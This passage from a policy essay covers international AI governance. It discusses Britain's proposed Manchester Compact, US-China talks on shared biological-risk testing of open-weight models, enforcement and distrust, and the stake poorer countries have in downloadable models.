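MacCarthy and Schonander regret that the network does not include China, whose companies publish most of the strongest open models. Members can still test those models, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. A Chinese partner could provide information that outsiders can't easily get, such as what a developer removed from the training data. It could also test a model before the public knows it exists, and ask the developer to delay the release if the results were bad.

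### The Manchester Compact

In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact", named after the city that will host the summit. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027* (2026) describes the compact's calls for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The prime minister's office added beneficial use as a fourth element.

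None of the four is specific to open weights. The table shows how each might apply to them.

| Element of the compact | What it could mean for open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Human oversight | The person running a copy can stop it, but the developer cannot stop every copy |
| Disclosure of risks and incidents | The developer can publish its test results, but will not see most later misuse |
| Independent checks | Outsiders can test the model before release and go on testing the same files afterwards |
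| Beneficial use | Cheap models that people can adapt are one way for poorer countries to benefit |

Independent checks fit open models best, while human oversight fits them worst, at least if it means that a developer must always be able to shut a model down. A compact with that requirement would in effect prohibit open weights. China would almost certainly reject it, and the United States probably would too. Britain would also be undermining its own policy, since in June it announced funding for computing power to support open-source developers, according to Computer Weekly's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (2026). Negotiators could avoid the problem by writing separate duties for before and after a model's release.

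The compact's chances are uncertain even without that dispute. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on preventing loss of control but needs the United States and China to join. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek retelling of a Politico report, describes American reservations, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek this agreement before it introduces its own dedicated AI law. If the talks drag on, British rules may be late as well.

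### The case for starting with biological weapons

American specialists disagree about how much to ask of China. MacCarthy and Schonander propose only regular meetings at which technical experts share methods and findings. Neither side would have to make concessions, and each would act on what it learned for its own reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander also describe two more ambitious proposals. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some limits on China's development of AI and modest ones on America's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism that sets red lines for hacking, biological weapons and other dangers.

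They would include the security of open models in these meetings, because neither country has worked out how to keep safeguards in place after a release. But they think it would be a mistake to press China to restrict its releases. Chinese officials would see this as an attempt to hold back their industry, and American policy encourages open models anyway.

Biological weapons may be the easiest subject to start with. Asia Society argues that misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons may be the most workable early agenda, since both governments have named the danger and neither wants others to gain these abilities. Hacking is more sensitive because the United States accuses China of cyberattacks on its infrastructure. Starting with biology also makes technical sense, because filtering training data has worked best there.

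To create a shared test, experts from both countries could agree on harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones, like the work with a stand-in virus in the trial with 153 novices. Each government would test its own developers' models before release, including versions retrained to stop refusing. The governments would then share their methods and overall scores, but not the models' answers. Once a developer published the weights, the other country could repeat the test to check the reported score. Negotiators rarely have such an easy way to check on each other, and this one depends on the weights being public.

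The Energy Department's work with Anthropic shows that a government can share a safeguard without revealing the secrets behind it. Its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The agency and Anthropic also developed a filter for dangerous nuclear requests, and other companies are now learning how it works. Hedlin makes a similar point about rivals, and compares sharing safer methods for open models with China to the way the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

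Testing could make holding a model back more worthwhile, though it would not be enough to make anyone do so. In the earlier invented example, a developer that held back avoided 25 expected deaths if a rival published three months later, but 500 if no rival published. Each developer is more likely to wait if it can see that the other has found the same danger and is waiting too. The real gain would be smaller than in the example, since a developer in a third country could still publish.

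### Distrust, secrecy and enforcement

Neither government thinks the other is acting in good faith, and PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each sees the other as the problem. Chinese state media and commentators have said that Washington asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times. The United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China three days before the Shenzhen meeting. American negotiators had kept chip controls out of the September talks on an alert system, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Leaving chip controls out makes the talks easier to hold but does not remove the suspicion.

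Test results can also reveal weaknesses. Asia Society explains that the US government keeps its thresholds for hacking ability classified partly because they could expose how the country attacks and defends computer systems. A list of biological tasks could similarly show which steps officials consider hardest for an attacker. Using harmless substitute tasks and sharing only overall scores would reduce the risk but make the exchange less informative. The two governments would probably keep their most realistic tests to themselves.

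Enforcement is the hardest problem. If a Chinese or American company published a model that had failed the shared test, the other country's testers could prove it within days, but sanctions or an end to the talks would come too late. An agreement to limit releases would therefore depend on each government controlling its own developers before they publish.

Neither government is well organised to do that. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both countries. Within the US government, CAISI has the most experience testing leading models, but it cannot block a release, and the White House pushed out one of its directors four days into the job. China has many agencies with an interest in AI, including its internet regulator, several ministries and the army, but none has clear authority to assess the most dangerous models. Asia Society expects a workable arrangement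 to take at least one or two years. Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones in less than a year, so several more generations would probably come out before then.

These objections are much stronger against a treaty on releases than against an exchange of methods. If China gave misleading answers about a model, the United States could still test the published weights, as it does now. The main danger would be officials trusting the exchange so much that they neglected their own tests and defences.

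The United States would also find it awkward to propose strict rules for open models while reportedly exempting its own from review. Hedlin argues that if both countries developed leading open-weight models, their commitments would be comparable and China would be less likely to see a proposal as a trick. That may be true, but his solution would put more powerful models in public circulation before the two governments had agreed on how to make them safe.

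### Countries that rely on downloadable models

Most countries have no company that can train a leading model, so without open weights they need a foreign company's permission to use one. The American order that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models in June made this dependence obvious. Asia Society suggests the episode may have pushed companies and national leaders to consider Chinese open models.

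The 28 partnerships that China announced in Shanghai fit this explanation, but they are weak evidence of what those governments think about safety. A country may sign because the models are cheap or because it wants good relations with Beijing. A country can also use Chinese models and still support testing them. AI Singapore, for instance, built on Alibaba's model while Singapore was helping the network of institutes develop joint tests.

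These countries are also exposed to the harms. A country with few security specialists would find attacks like the South Korean bank breaches even harder to stop, and it would have no say over when Moonshot or Meta published a model. It would therefore benefit from early warnings and from test results it could not produce itself.

Poorer countries' interests would conflict with those of the larger powers if the larger powers agreed to restrict releases. A short delay for models with dangerous biological or hacking abilities would not affect a farmer who uses a phone to diagnose crop disease. But a broad limit on capable models would leave poorer countries paying American or Chinese companies for access, which those companies or their governments could withdraw. These countries have good reason to support shared testing but to distrust a deal on releases that the United States and China negotiated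 without them.
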